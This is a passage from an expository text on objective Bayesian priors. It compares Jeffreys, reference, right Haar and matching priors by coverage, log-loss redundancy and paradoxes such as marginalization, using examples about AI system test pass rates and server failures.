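- If readings are uniform between θ and θ², with θ above 1, the range of possible data moves with the parameter and the Jeffreys rule does not apply. There is no symmetry group to help either. The recipe still works, and Berger and colleagues obtain an explicit formula.
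- If each reading has an even chance of coming from a normal distribution with mean zero or from one with unknown mean θ, all the readings could have come from the first. The likelihood then never falls to zero, however large θ is, and both the flat prior and the Jeffreys prior give posteriors of infinite mass. Berger and colleagues know of no natural objective prior for this model.
- If the parameter has finitely many possible values and the data can distinguish them all, the reference prior gives them equal probability, whatever the model. That brings back the puzzle about life around Sirius, where the answer depended on how finely we divided the possibilities.

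Bernardo's method can also incorporate knowledge that everyone accepts, by considering only priors consistent with it. If engineers agree in advance on the mean and variance of a location parameter, the reference prior is the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

### Putting the parameters in order

When a model has several parameters, maximizing the information about all of them together usually leads to the Jeffreys prior for the full matrix. In the normal model that is the 1/σ² prior, whose intervals are too narrow. Bernardo instead asks which quantity we want to learn about, and treats the others as nuisance parameters. The procedure for a quantity of interest θ and a nuisance parameter λ is as follows:

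1. Hold θ fixed and find the reference prior for λ.
2. Average the likelihood over that prior, which leaves a model with θ as its only parameter.
3. Find the reference prior for θ in this smaller model.
4. Multiply the two priors together.

If the prior in the first step is improper, we do the calculation on bounded ranges and take a limit. With more parameters, we rank them by importance and remove them one at a time, starting with the least important. For a normal mean with unknown standard deviation σ, the result is 1/σ, the right Haar prior, although the procedure does not use the group.

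The choice of quantity of interest can greatly change the posterior. In the 1980s, someone in the Galápagos asked Bernardo whether all the turtles on a volcanic island shared a feature that distinguished them from mainland turtles, given that all 225 in a sample had it. Suppose the island has 10,000 turtles. If the quantity of interest is the number with the feature, the reference prior is uniform from 0 to 10,000, and the posterior probability that all of them have it is 2.3%. If the quantity of interest is whether all of them have it, the reference prior assigns probability 1/2 to each answer, and that posterior probability is 99.6%.

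Bernardo regards the second answer as the right one for the zoologists' question, and it is closer to what they would conclude. But both calculations use the same data and sampling model, so the model alone does not determine the prior. The procedure also needs a statement of what the analysis is for.

### The cost of not knowing the parameter

Forecasting gives another justification for the Jeffreys prior. Suppose a forecaster must state the probability of a pass before each test. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In base 2, the total log loss is within about one bit of the length of the message needed to record the results using a code built from the forecasts. Someone who knew the true success rate would have the smallest expected loss. Information theorists call the forecaster's excess over this minimum the redundancy.

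A prior turns into forecasts through Bayes' rule. After x passes in n tests, the flat prior gives the next pass a probability of (x + 1)/(n + 2), and the Jeffreys prior gives it (x + 1/2)/(n + 1). For nine passes in ten these are 0.833 and 0.864. In a smooth one-parameter model, the expected excess loss over n observations is approximately

½ log n + c + log [√I(θ)/π(θ)],

where I(θ) is now the information in one observation. The normalized Jeffreys prior makes the last term the same for every θ. Any other proper prior has a lower density than the Jeffreys prior somewhere, and at those values its excess loss is higher. The Jeffreys prior therefore minimizes the worst case.

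Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved this in the early 1990s. The result is closely connected to Bernardo's method, because when forecasts use a given prior, their excess loss averaged over that prior equals the mutual information. An opponent who wanted to make the average excess loss as large as possible would draw the true parameter from the Jeffreys prior, at least when there are many observations.

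The table gives the expected excess loss over 1,000 tests, calculated from the binomial model.

| True success rate | Excess loss with flat prior (bits) | Excess loss with Jeffreys prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.8 |

The flat prior does slightly better for a mediocre system and much worse for a reliable one. The last row also shows a limit of the theorem. *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding* explains that Clarke and Barron's result covers parameters in a closed, bounded region that stays away from the edges of the parameter space. At the edge, where a system always passes or always fails, the Jeffreys prior uses an extra 1.2 bits. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (2017) proves that this kind of excess does not vanish with more data, so the Jeffreys prior is not quite the best worst-case choice when edge values are possible.

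The theorem matters for AI because it compares priors by log loss, which developers already minimize when they train language models and most classifiers. The comparison does not require anyone to believe the prior. How much the choice of prior matters in practice depends on the number of parameters. Here the excess loss is under 0.01 bits per test, so the choice hardly matters. But each additional parameter adds another ½ log n to the total excess, and the formula holds only when the data are plentiful relative to the parameters and the Fisher information matrix can be inverted. Neural networks often violate both conditions. The theorem also concerns the worst parameter value, whereas training reduces the average loss on one particular dataset.

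Which prior has the smallest worst-case loss depends on which losses we count, and the conclusion changes again if we count only forecasts made after many observations. For counts in several categories, *Asymptotically minimax Bayesian predictive densities for multinomial models* (2011) proves that the Jeffreys prior no longer minimizes the worst-case loss, because it does badly when a category is very rare. *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities* (2006) finds that the Jeffreys prior does minimize it for a location in three or more dimensions, but that another prior is never worse and sometimes better. By contrast, Beta(1/2, 1/2) is the minimax prior for a success rate under the measure of regret used in *Nonsubjective priors via predictive relative entropy regret*.

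### One test log and two plans

Both the Jeffreys prior and the reference prior average over data that might have occurred, so they depend on how the experimenter planned to collect the data. Suppose two engineers have identical test logs, in which an AI agent passes 3 of 12 difficult tasks and the third pass comes on the last task. One engineer had planned to run 12 tasks, while the other had planned to stop at the third pass.

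The first engineer's prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the posterior is Beta(3.5, 9.5), with mean 0.269. The second engineer's number of tasks is random and averages 3/p. The Fisher information is this average times the information in each task, which gives 3/(p²(1 − p)). The prior is proportional to its square root, 1/(p√(1 − p)), and the posterior is Beta(3, 9.5), with mean 0.240. The second plan produces more data when the success rate is low, so low rates are easier to tell apart and get more prior weight than under the first.

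Many statisticians object that the engineers' intentions should not matter once the results are known. The probability of the data is 220p³(1 − p)⁹ under the first plan and 55p³(1 − p)⁹ under the second. The constants differ only because they count different possible sequences, and they cancel in Bayes' rule. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence about p is in the likelihood function, so two experiments with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. Deriving a new prior for each plan violates this principle, which a Bayesian with one fixed prior obeys automatically.

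The two posterior means differ modestly here, by about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation, and the difference shrinks with more data. With 300 passes in 1,200 tasks, it is only 0.0003. The objection is mainly one of principle, because a prior that changes with the stopping rule cannot describe what anyone believed about the agent beforehand.

Bernardo agrees that a reference prior does not describe anyone's beliefs. In his view, the likelihood principle applies after the data arrive, whereas a reference prior is a convention derived beforehand for a particular experiment. It represents a state in which as much as possible remains to be learned from that experiment, so a different experiment calls for a different prior. Scientists already have to report their design along with their results, and he suggests that they also report the reference posterior, perhaps for several possible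 designs, so that readers can see how much the conclusions depend on the prior.

This reply is persuasive for anyone who wants coverage. Coverage is an average over datasets that might have occurred, so it also depends on the stopping rule. We cannot ask for intervals that contain the truth 95% of the time under the actual plan and also insist that the plan is irrelevant. The objection is stronger for those who accept the likelihood principle and don't care about coverage.

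Even so, the plan is not always clear enough to determine a prior. Kass and Wasserman discuss a time series in which each value is a multiple ρ of the previous one plus noise. If "repeating the experiment" means observing many separate runs of the same length, the resulting prior is the Jeffreys prior, which depends on that length. If it means observing one run for longer and longer, the resulting prior for ρ between −1 and 1 is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²) and does not depend on the length.

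Testing in stages causes a similar difficulty. Suppose an engineer runs 12 tasks and then continues until she sees three more passes. If she derives her prior from the first stage and updates it with all the results, she starts from Beta(1/2, 1/2). If the stages had come in the opposite order, she would have started from 1/(p√(1 − p)), and the same pooled results would have given a different posterior. She can avoid this by deriving one prior for the whole program, based on an expected 12 + 3/p tasks, but only if she knows the whole program before the first test.

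## How often do intervals from objective priors contain the truth, and what does that justify?

The Jeffreys prior changes with the test plan, which makes sense mainly to someone who wants coverage, so we need to know how much coverage it provides. Clarke and Ghosal (2008), in *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics*, explain that as data accumulate in a smooth model, the posterior comes to have the same spread as the sampling error of the best-fitting estimate. Its intervals therefore approach their stated coverage whatever the prior, though the prior affects how fast this happens.

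### The Welch–Peers theorem

Suppose an engineer records n waiting times between server failures, and the waits follow an exponential distribution with unknown failure rate λ. The Jeffreys prior for this model, 1/λ, is also the right Haar prior, so its limits have exact coverage. A flat prior on λ gives limits that are too high. The table shows how often the true rate lies below the flat prior's 95% upper limit, above its 95% lower limit, and between the two.

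| Waits, n | Below the 95% upper limit | Above the 95% lower limit | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.3% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| 40 | 96.4% | 93.1% | 89.4% |
| 160 | 95.7% | 94.1% | 89.9% |

With four times as much data, the coverage errors of the one-sided limits roughly halve, so they are of order 1/√n. The coverage error of the two-sided interval falls by a factor of four, so it is of order 1/n. It falls faster because both limits are too high by similar amounts, so their coverage errors largely cancel. A two-sided interval can therefore have good coverage even when most of its misses are on one side, which is why theorists study one-sided limits.

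A prior is first-order matching if the coverage error of its one-sided limits is of order 1/n, and second-order matching if the error is of order 1/n^(3/2). Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, showed that in regular models with one parameter, the Jeffreys prior is first-order matching and no other prior is. Their argument runs as follows:

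1. For each dataset, let r be the posterior probability that the parameter lies below its true value θ. The 95% upper limit is above θ exactly when r is at most 0.95. All one-sided limits therefore have the right coverage if r is uniformly distributed over repeated datasets. Equivalently, if z is the point on the standard normal curve with probability r to its left, z must have a standard normal distribution.
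2. Expand the log-likelihood around its peak. The quadratic term makes the posterior normal. The cubic term, which measures the likelihood's asymmetry, and the slope of the log prior each add a correction of order 1/√n.
3. Average over datasets with θ fixed. To this order z is still normal with variance 1, but its mean is −(1/√(nI(θ))) × d/dθ log[π(θ)/√I(θ)], where I(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation.
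4. This mean is zero at every θ only if π(θ) is proportional to √I(θ).

In the server example, √I is 1/λ, so the flat prior gives z a mean of −1/√n. The normal curve has height 0.103 at its 95% point, so the coverage of the upper limit should be too high by about 0.103/√n. For 160 waits, this excess is 0.8 percentage points, close to the errors in the table.

Ghosh gives a shorter heuristic argument. If we rewrite the parameter on a scale where the Fisher information is constant, the estimate is approximately normal with a known, constant standard error. The problem then resembles estimating a location parameter, for which a flat prior has exact coverage. Converting that flat prior back to the original scale gives a prior proportional to √I.

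Welch and Peers also carried the expansion one step further. The Jeffreys prior still gives z the right mean, but the variance is generally wrong by an amount of order 1/n. The variance is right only if the skewness of the score is the same at every θ, as it is in location and scale models. The condition fails in Ghosh's example, where the only unknown is the correlation between two standard normal variables. Since only the Jeffreys prior is first-order matching, and it fails at second order here, this model has no second-order matching prior.

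Using a different weight function for each confidence level can reduce the error further, but the limits for different levels may then be in the wrong order, with the 97.5% upper limit below the 95% one. Welch and Peers wanted confidence limits and used the Bayesian formula only as a convenient way to compute them. They did not regard their weights as prior probabilities.

### Ten tests with a known success rate

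The theorem does not strictly apply to the AI system's ten tests, because pass counts are whole numbers. This makes coverage jump by amounts of order 1/√n around the trend that the theorem describes.

The coverage at any true rate is the sum of the binomial probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for ten trials. Brown and colleagues published the Jeffreys limits we use, which extend to 1 after ten passes and to 0 after none. The last column is for the standard textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors.

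| True success rate | Jeffreys prior | Flat prior | Textbook interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.6 | 94.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% |
| 0.7 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 84.0% |
| 0.78 | 86.9% | 95.2% | 90.6% |
| 0.9 | 98.7% | 93.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.95 | 98.8% | 91.4% | 40.0% |
| 0.98 | 98.4% | 81.7% | 18.3% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The Jeffreys prior does better than the flat prior for reliable systems but can do worse at lower true rates. At a true rate of 0.78, its coverage is eight points lower, because ten passes in ten give an interval that starts at 0.783. When the true rate is 0.9 or higher, every flat-prior interval that misses the true rate lies entirely below it. The formula for the mean of z predicts this direction, since at 0.9 with ten tests the flat prior moves the posterior down by about 0.42 standard deviations.

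Brown and colleagues compared the Jeffreys interval with the textbook interval and several others. The flat prior was not among their main candidates. For 40 or fewer trials, they recommend either the Jeffreys interval or the Wilson interval, which comes from inverting a normal-approximation test. They found the textbook interval erratic even in large samples. With a true rate of 0.005, its coverage falls from 94.5% after 591 trials to 79.2% after 592. When they averaged coverage over all true rates with equal weight, the Jeffreys interval came very close to 95% even in small samples. This result was not guaranteed, whereas a 95% interval from the flat prior must average 95% coverage because that prior also gives all true rates equal weight.

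They also propose a fix for the dips in coverage near 0 and 1. The modified interval extends to 1 after nine passes in ten, and starts at 0.692 instead of 0.783 after ten in ten. This raises the coverage at 0.78 to 95.2% and at 0.99 to 99.6%. The modified intervals contain more than 95% of the posterior probability, so the extra coverage comes from widening the intervals, not from a better prior.

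### Many solutions with a nuisance parameter

Peers extended the theorem in 1965 to models with nuisance parameters. Let θ₁ be the quantity of interest and θ₂, …, θₚ the nuisance parameters, and write Iʲᵏ for the entries of the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. A prior π is first-order matching for θ₁ if

Σⱼ ∂/∂θⱼ [π(θ) Iʲ¹/√I¹¹] = 0,

where the sum runs over all p parameters. With one parameter, this equation makes π/√I constant, which is the Jeffreys prior again. With more, a single equation has to determine a function of several variables, and it usually has infinitely many solutions.

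For the processor's temperature, with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the inverse matrix is diagonal, with entries σ² and σ²/2. If μ is the quantity of interest, the equation reduces to ∂π/∂μ = 0, so any prior that depends only on σ is first-order matching. This includes both 1/σ and 1/σ², even though the intervals from 1/σ² are much too narrow with two or three readings. First-order matching concerns only how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, so the error can still be large in a small sample. If σ is of interest instead, the solutions are 1/σ multiplied by any function of μ. Only 1/σ, up to a constant, solves both equations.

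Requiring second-order matching often narrows the choice of prior. For the mean, only 1/σ satisfies the second-order condition in Ghosh's survey. The survey also lists every function of σ as second-order matching, but this appears to be a slip. In a direct calculation with 1/σ², the coverage of a 95% interval falls short by about 0.115/n, an error of order 1/n, which is too large for second-order matching.

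Second-order matching priors do not always agree with the reference priors that Bernardo's method produces. For the mean of a gamma distribution with unknown shape, Ghosh reports a single second-order matching prior, and it differs from the reference prior. In mixture models, where each observation comes from one of several distributions, *Coherent frequentism* (2009) cites a result that every second-order matching prior must depend on the data. Such a prior does not describe what was known before the data arrived.

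### When do exact matching priors exist?

In one-parameter models with continuous data, exact matching at every level is rare. Welch and Peers cite Dennis Lindley's 1958 result that, for a single observation, a prior can achieve it only if we can transform the observation and the parameter so that the model becomes a location model.

The situation changes if we settle for one confidence level and accept coverage above it. Duanmu, Roy and Smith (2020), in *Existence of Matching Priors on Compact Spaces*, call a prior matching if its 95% credible regions have coverage of at least 95% at every parameter value. They prove that such a prior exists if the parameter space is compact, like the range from 0 to 1 with its endpoints included, and if the probability that the region leaves out any given parameter value changes continuously with the data and the prior.

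Standard credible regions usually break the continuity condition. Suppose slightly more than 95% of the posterior lies within 0.1 of zero and the rest lies 10 to 11 units away on either side. The 95% region centered on the mean is then tiny, but if the central share falls slightly below 95%, the region has to extend past 10. Duanmu and colleagues avoid this jump by softening the region's edge, which means including values near it with a probability between 0 and 1. The softened regions can be made as close to the standard ones as we like, and a matching prior exists for them.

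Their proof does not show how to find the prior. In a model with a single pass-or-fail test, they tried applying the map from the proof repeatedly on a grid of 500 success rates. After 25 rounds, the coverage was about 94.9%.

For that model they also give an exact matching prior, which puts probability 1/2 on a success rate of 0.05 and 1/2 on 0.95. After a pass, the engineer reports that the rate is above 0.05, and after a failure that it is below 0.95. Each statement has posterior probability 95%. The engineer's report is also correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rate. If the rate is 0.97, for example, the report is wrong only when the system fails the test, which happens 3% of the time. Yet no one believes that an AI system's success rate must be either 0.05 or 0.95, so a prior can guarantee coverage and still be an absurd description of what we know.

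Sweeting (2011), in *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, notes that in a one-parameter model we can make any prior match to higher order by choosing a suitably shaped region. The uniqueness of the Jeffreys prior therefore depends on using one-sided limits.

### What does a good record justify?

In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) defends objective Bayesian methods largely on their performance. He argues that scientists and regulators use statistics to get results that don't depend on the analyst's opinions, so a method must succeed in repeated use and also give sensible answers for the data actually observed.

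Berger's main example began with a psychiatrist who wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has a disease. That probability depends on three unknown rates: how common the disease is, and how often the test is positive in people with and without it. Berger suggested giving each rate a Jeffreys prior, drawing 10,000 values from the posteriors and computing the disease probability for each draw. In simulations with 20 observations per rate, he compared the resulting 95% intervals with those from three classical methods. For three settings of the true rates, the Bayesian intervals missed 5.6%, 4.7% and 5.2% of the time. A method based on log odds missed 3.1%, 0.2% and 4.4%, and in the last setting nearly all its misses were on one side. The best classical method missed 5.3%, 3.7% and 4.5%, so the Bayesian advantage in coverage was modest. Berger reports that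 the Bayesian intervals were also shorter on average.

This is better evidence than the theorem alone. The priors were derived for the three separate rates and not for the disease probability, so nothing guaranteed the result. But the evidence comes from only a few true values in one model.

Berger thinks a best objective analysis is often possible for a specific question. But he thinks a completely coherent objective method is unattainable, and that statisticians will have to settle for conventions elsewhere, including in most model comparison. This brings him close to Kass and Wasserman's view of default priors as conventions. On that view, good coverage is a reason to adopt one convention over another, but it is not evidence that the success rates of real AI systems follow a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution.

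Subjective Bayesians object that a prior should represent what someone believes. Suppose an engineer has tested many similar systems and expects a success rate near 0.9, so she uses a Beta(18, 2) prior. With ten new tests, her 95% intervals contain the true rate in 99.8% of datasets if that rate is 0.9, but in only 5.5% if it is 0.5. A frequentist would call the second figure far too low. She can answer that her prior gives rates below 0.5 a probability of about 1 in 26,000, so she has no reason to weaken her conclusions about likely systems to guard against such an unlikely one.

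Her answer is sound if her experience carries over to the new system. If the new system is of a different kind, she may be badly wrong, and more calculation with the same prior will not reveal the error. Fixed-parameter coverage protects against this. The value of this protection depends on how far we trust the information in the prior, so coverage cannot show that ignoring good information is rational.

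Berger replies that real subjective priors fall well short of the ideal. In a fuel-economy analysis with about 3,000 parameters, he and his colleagues asked statistically trained engineers for priors on the parameters that had almost no data. The engineers were far too confident, and their distributions rarely overlapped. They also had time to specify only a few features of each prior, so the analysts filled in the rest by convention. This is a strong practical argument for default priors when expert time is short, but it doesn't undermine a prior that an engineer bases on a solid record of similar systems.

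The statistician Donald Fraser criticized default priors, holding that when a prior doesn't describe real frequencies, the posterior interval is only an approximation to a confidence interval. He held that this approximation can be seriously misleading when the quantity of interest is a curved function of the parameters. For example, suppose the two coordinates of a point are each measured with a normal error of standard deviation 1 and given a flat prior. Intervals for either coordinate have exact coverage. But the flat prior puts more weight on large distances from the origin, because a ring of a given thickness has more area when its radius is larger. The lower limits for the point's distance from the origin are therefore too high.

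If the true distance is 5, the 95% lower limit is below it about 93% of the time. At a true distance of 1, this falls to 83%. At zero, the limit is never below the true distance, because it is always positive. Stein's example with a hundred quantities shows the same effect on a larger scale. Defenders of reference priors can reply that distance needs its own prior. Using one fixes this interval, but defenders who make this reply concede Fraser's point that a posterior with excellent coverage for some quantities is not guaranteed to have good coverage for others calculated from it.

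### The data in hand

Coverage is an average over possible datasets, so it can be misleading about the one that occurred. Clarke and Ghosal illustrate this with observations spread uniformly over a range of length 1 whose position is unknown. For example, suppose a server's response takes a fixed time θ plus a random lag that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 second. We time two responses and report the interval from the shorter to the longer. This interval contains the true average response time, θ + 0.5, in exactly half of all datasets, so it is a valid 50% confidence interval.

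Suppose the two times are 5.1 and 6.0 seconds. Then θ must be between 5.0 and 5.1, so the average response time is between 5.5 and 5.6 seconds. The interval from 5.1 to 6.0 certainly contains the average, so it would be silly to report 50% confidence. The interval is certain to contain the average whenever the two times differ by more than half a second, which happens in a quarter of datasets. In the remaining three quarters, it contains the average only a third of the time.

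Ronald Fisher called such groups recognizable subsets, because we can tell from the data which group a dataset belongs to. Here we can tell from the gap between the two times. The gap is an ancillary statistic, which means its distribution does not depend on θ. We can't learn anything about θ from the gap alone, but we can use it to judge how precise this dataset is. Fisher's remedy was to calculate coverage only over datasets with the same value of the ancillary statistic.

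A flat prior on θ does this automatically. For the times above, the posterior for the average is uniform from 5.5 to 5.6, and the central 50% interval is 5.525 to 5.575. If the times had been 0.1 seconds apart, the interval would have been nine times as wide. The interval's coverage is 50% for every gap. Welch and Peers proved that, for location models in general, a flat prior gives exact coverage even among datasets with the same differences between observations. The right Haar prior 1/σ has the same property in location–scale models. This conditional matching is a much better reason to trust an interval than average coverage, because it applies to datasets like the one we have.

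It still does not remove every recognizable subset. Suppose x is a single normal measurement of θ with standard deviation 1. The flat prior gives θ < x a posterior probability of 1/2, and in repeated sampling θ is below x half the time. But among the datasets in which x is positive, θ is below x more than half the time, whatever the value of θ. It is below x in all of them if θ is zero or less, and in 59% of them if θ is 1. Someone who bets at even odds that θ < x, but only when x is positive, therefore has a positive expected profit for every value of θ.

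Berger discusses this incoherence and thinks it shows only that immunity to betting is too strict a standard for communicating results, since almost any objective method would give the answer 1/2. The bettor's advantage is also small when θ is large. At θ = 3, he wins 50.07% of his bets. A proper prior rules out such schemes because bets at its posterior odds have an expected profit of zero for every dataset, so they cannot have a positive expected profit at every parameter value. Duanmu and colleagues point out this link between matching priors and confidence sets that are safe against betting. But their two-point prior shows that a prior can offer this protection without describing anyone's beliefs.

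### Checking a prior and choosing one

Good coverage is evidence for a prior only if we didn't choose the prior to achieve it. Jeffreys had reasons for his rule that were unrelated to coverage, and Welch and Peers showed 17 years later that it reduces coverage errors. The prior could have failed this test, so its success is some evidence for the rule. If we instead choose a prior by solving Peers's equation, first-order coverage is guaranteed, so observing it is no further evidence for the prior. We then need other grounds for choosing among the solutions, such as small-sample performance or conditional coverage.

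Testing a prior on simulated data is useful wherever the prior came from. Sweeting describes ten measurements between 529 and 535, analyzed with a supposedly vague prior. The mean has a normal prior centered on zero with variance 1,000, and the precision, the inverse of the measurement variance, has a very spread-out gamma prior. The posterior mean of the unknown average comes out close to zero. Even a variance of 5,000 makes the prior too narrow, and a standard simulation method started near the data can run for a long time without revealing the problem. An engineer who simulated datasets with a true average of 532 and computed the posterior accurately would find the problem at once, because the intervals would almost never contain 532. She would not find it if she drew the true averages from the prior instead.

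## Does one prior serve when a model has several unknowns?

Reference priors and matching priors both depend on the quantity of interest, so an engineer who wants to estimate several quantities from one dataset may need several priors. This is awkward if she wants a forecast that depends on all the parameters, or an estimate of an unusual quantity for which nobody has derived a prior. She can avoid the problem in the normal model, because the right Haar prior 1/σ is also the reference prior for both the mean and the standard deviation, but the problem often remains in slightly larger models.

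### Two variables and two right Haar priors

Suppose the engineer records the processor's power consumption as well as its temperature. She treats each pair of readings as a draw from a bivariate normal distribution, which has five unknowns: the mean temperature μ₁, the mean power μ₂, their standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation ρ.

To find a right Haar prior, she needs a group of transformations that can turn any parameter values into any others. Changes of units are not enough, because they don't alter the size of the correlation. Adding a multiple of the temperature to the power does alter it, and the new pair is still bivariate normal. These transformations and changes of units together form a group whose right Haar prior is 1/(σ₁²(1 − ρ²)).

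But she could just as well add multiples of the power to the temperature. That gives a different group, with the right Haar prior 1/(σ₂²(1 − ρ²)). If she allowed both operations, the theorem on exact coverage would not apply, because it requires exactly one transformation from one set of parameter values to another, and there would be many. The model has infinitely many right Haar priors, because any weighted sum of the two variables can take the place of the temperature in the first group.

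*Objective Priors for the Bivariate Normal Model* (Berger and Sun, 2008) proves that the first prior gives exact coverage for the mean and standard deviation of the temperature, for the correlation, and for the slope in a regression of power on temperature. *Probability matching priors for some parameters of the bivariate normal distribution* (Ghosh, Santra and Kim, 2008) adds that this prior satisfies four definitions of matching for the slope and two other quantities. The prior does worse for the power. Its intervals for the mean, μ₂, satisfy only the first-order condition, and its one-sided limits for the standard deviation, σ₂, fail even that. The second prior has the same strengths and weaknesses with the variables exchanged.

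The table shows the coverage of 95% one-sided limits when the true correlation is zero. The figures for the correlation come from the exact distributions, and those marked "about" are approximations.

| Prior | Lower limit for σ₁, 20 pairs | Lower limit for σ₂, 20 pairs | Upper limit for ρ, 3 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(σ₁²(1 − ρ²)), right Haar | 95% | about 91% | 95% |
| 1/(σ₂²(1 − ρ²)), right Haar | about 91% | 95% | 95% |
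| 1/(σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²)²), Jeffreys | 95% | 95% | 79.8% |
| 1/(σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)) | about 93% | about 93% | 92.4% |

Berger and Sun recommend the prior in the last row for general use. They considered 21 quantities that statisticians had studied in this model, and judged priors by their coverage, ease of computation and whether they were reference priors. For nine of the quantities, they also computed the coverage of eight priors with only three pairs of readings, the smallest and hardest case. No prior did well for the variance in the direction of greatest spread. For the other quantities, only two priors had no serious failures. The two performed almost identically, and Berger and Sun chose the simpler and better-known one.

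This prior is a compromise, since it isn't first-order matching for either standard deviation. It is the geometric mean of the two right Haar priors, the square root of their product. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) report in *Overall Objective Priors* that the ordinary average of the two is worse than either prior alone. The weights in an ordinary average are also arbitrary, because improper priors have no finite total mass to fix their relative size. If the engineer switched from watts to milliwatts and averaged the same two formulas, their relative weight would change by a factor of a million. The geometric mean would change only by a constant factor, which has no effect on the posterior.

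### The marginalization paradox

The right Haar priors give exact coverage for the correlation, even with three pairs of readings, but they lead to a conflict with the ordinary rules of probability.

With the first right Haar prior, the posterior for ρ depends on the data only through the sample correlation r. The distribution of r depends only on ρ. Suppose the engineer has all the readings and tells a colleague only the value of r. The colleague should be able to put a prior on ρ, multiply it by the probability of r, and reach the engineer's posterior. This always works with a proper prior, because the colleague's posterior is then an average of the engineer's posteriors over all datasets with that r, and those posteriors are identical.

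With the right Haar prior it fails, as we can check for three pairs of readings:

1. If r = 0, the engineer's posterior for ρ is uniform between −1 and 1. The likelihood of r = 0 is proportional to 1 − ρ², so the colleague can match this posterior only with the prior 1/(1 − ρ²).
2. If r = 0.5, the engineer gives a negative correlation a probability of 0.333. The colleague's prior from the first step gives it 0.299.

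No single prior on ρ works for both values of r. Berger and Sun credit David Brillinger with the general proof, in 1962, that no prior on ρ alone can reproduce this posterior. Statisticians call such a conflict a marginalization paradox.

The general-purpose prior 1/(σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)) avoids the paradox because its posterior for ρ is exactly the one the colleague gets from 1/(1 − ρ²). However, it loses a little coverage, as the last row of the table shows. Berger and Sun know of no way to decide between exact coverage and avoiding the paradox, so they present both priors as possible objective answers. The same dilemma arises for the ratio μ₁/σ₁.

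An engineer who uses posterior intervals only for their coverage can tolerate the paradox. It is more troubling for anyone who wants to treat the posterior as an ordinary probability distribution, because two people with all the relevant information about ρ cannot agree on its posterior distribution.

### Ten thousand means

The opening section gave an example of many quantities, each measured once with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Flat priors gave exact intervals for each quantity but greatly overstated the sum of their squares. Measuring more quantities does not remove this error. Let μ₁, …, μₘ be the true values, x₁, …, xₘ the measurements, and θ the average of the μᵢ². The posterior for μᵢ has mean xᵢ and variance 1, so the posterior mean of μᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1. Since xᵢ² averages μᵢ² + 1 over repeated datasets, the posterior mean of θ approaches the true value plus 2 as m grows.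 The posterior variance of μᵢ² is 4xᵢ² + 2, so the posterior variance of θ is about (4θ + 6)/m, which shrinks to zero.

With 10,000 quantities and a true θ of 1, the posterior is centered near 3 and has a standard deviation of only 0.03. Neither rule from the earlier sections prevents this, because both give the flat prior. It is the right Haar prior for shifts of the measurements, and it is also the Jeffreys prior because the Fisher information is constant.

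A different prior corrects the estimate of θ. Berger and colleagues treat the means as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance τ², so that the typical size of the means can be estimated from the data. Each measurement then has variance 1 + τ², and the reference prior for τ² is 1/(1 + τ²). In the example with θ = 1, the average of the xᵢ² is about 2, so the posterior for τ² concentrates near 1. Given τ² = 1, the posterior for μᵢ has mean xᵢ/2 and variance 1/2. The posterior mean of θ is therefore about 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, the true value.

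Berger and colleagues consider this prior satisfactory for the individual means too, because many statisticians prefer shrunken estimates to the raw measurements. But its coverage can be poor for a particular fixed mean. Suppose one of the 10,000 means is 5, while θ is still 1. The 95% interval for that mean is xᵢ/2 ± 1.39, which contains 5 only if the measurement exceeds 7.23. That happens in 1.3% of datasets, whereas the flat prior's interval contains 5 in 95% of them. The flat prior is therefore better for an engineer who cares about one unusual component, even though it gives a badly wrong answer for θ.

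Extra unknowns can also distort an estimate in the other direction. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, discusses a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Suppose the engineer measures each of many processors twice, and the processors have different mean temperatures but the same measurement variance σ². Each pair of readings gives one independent comparison for estimating σ². The Jeffreys prior, however, contains an extra factor of 1/σ for every unknown mean, and each factor has the same effect as adding a second comparison with a difference of zero. The posterior therefore converges to half the true variance, whereas with the prior 1/σ it converges to the correct value.

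### Three failures in a thousand categories

Suppose an engineer sorts an AI system's failures into 1,000 types. The system has failed three times, twice with type 240 and once with type 876. How likely is the next failure to be of either type?

For the probabilities of m categories, the Jeffreys prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Its effect is to add 1/2 to every count. The posterior mean for a type with x failures is

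(x + 1/2)/(3 + 1,000/2) = (x + 1/2)/503.

This gives 2.5/503 for type 240 and 1.5/503 for type 876, a total of 4/503, or 0.8%. The 998 types that have never occurred share the other 99.2%. Adding 1/2 to one count does little harm, but adding it to a thousand counts adds 500 imaginary failures to only three real ones. A flat prior is worse, because it adds 1 to every count. A prior that adds nothing gives a posterior of infinite mass if any type has no failures.

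Berger and colleagues recommend adding 1/m instead, so that the imaginary failures total one however many categories there are. Type 240 then gets a probability of about 0.50, type 876 gets 0.25, and the other types share 0.25. These probabilities fit the data much better. If failures were spread evenly over 1,000 types, three failures would all be of different types 99.7% of the time, so the repeated type is strong evidence that failures are concentrated.

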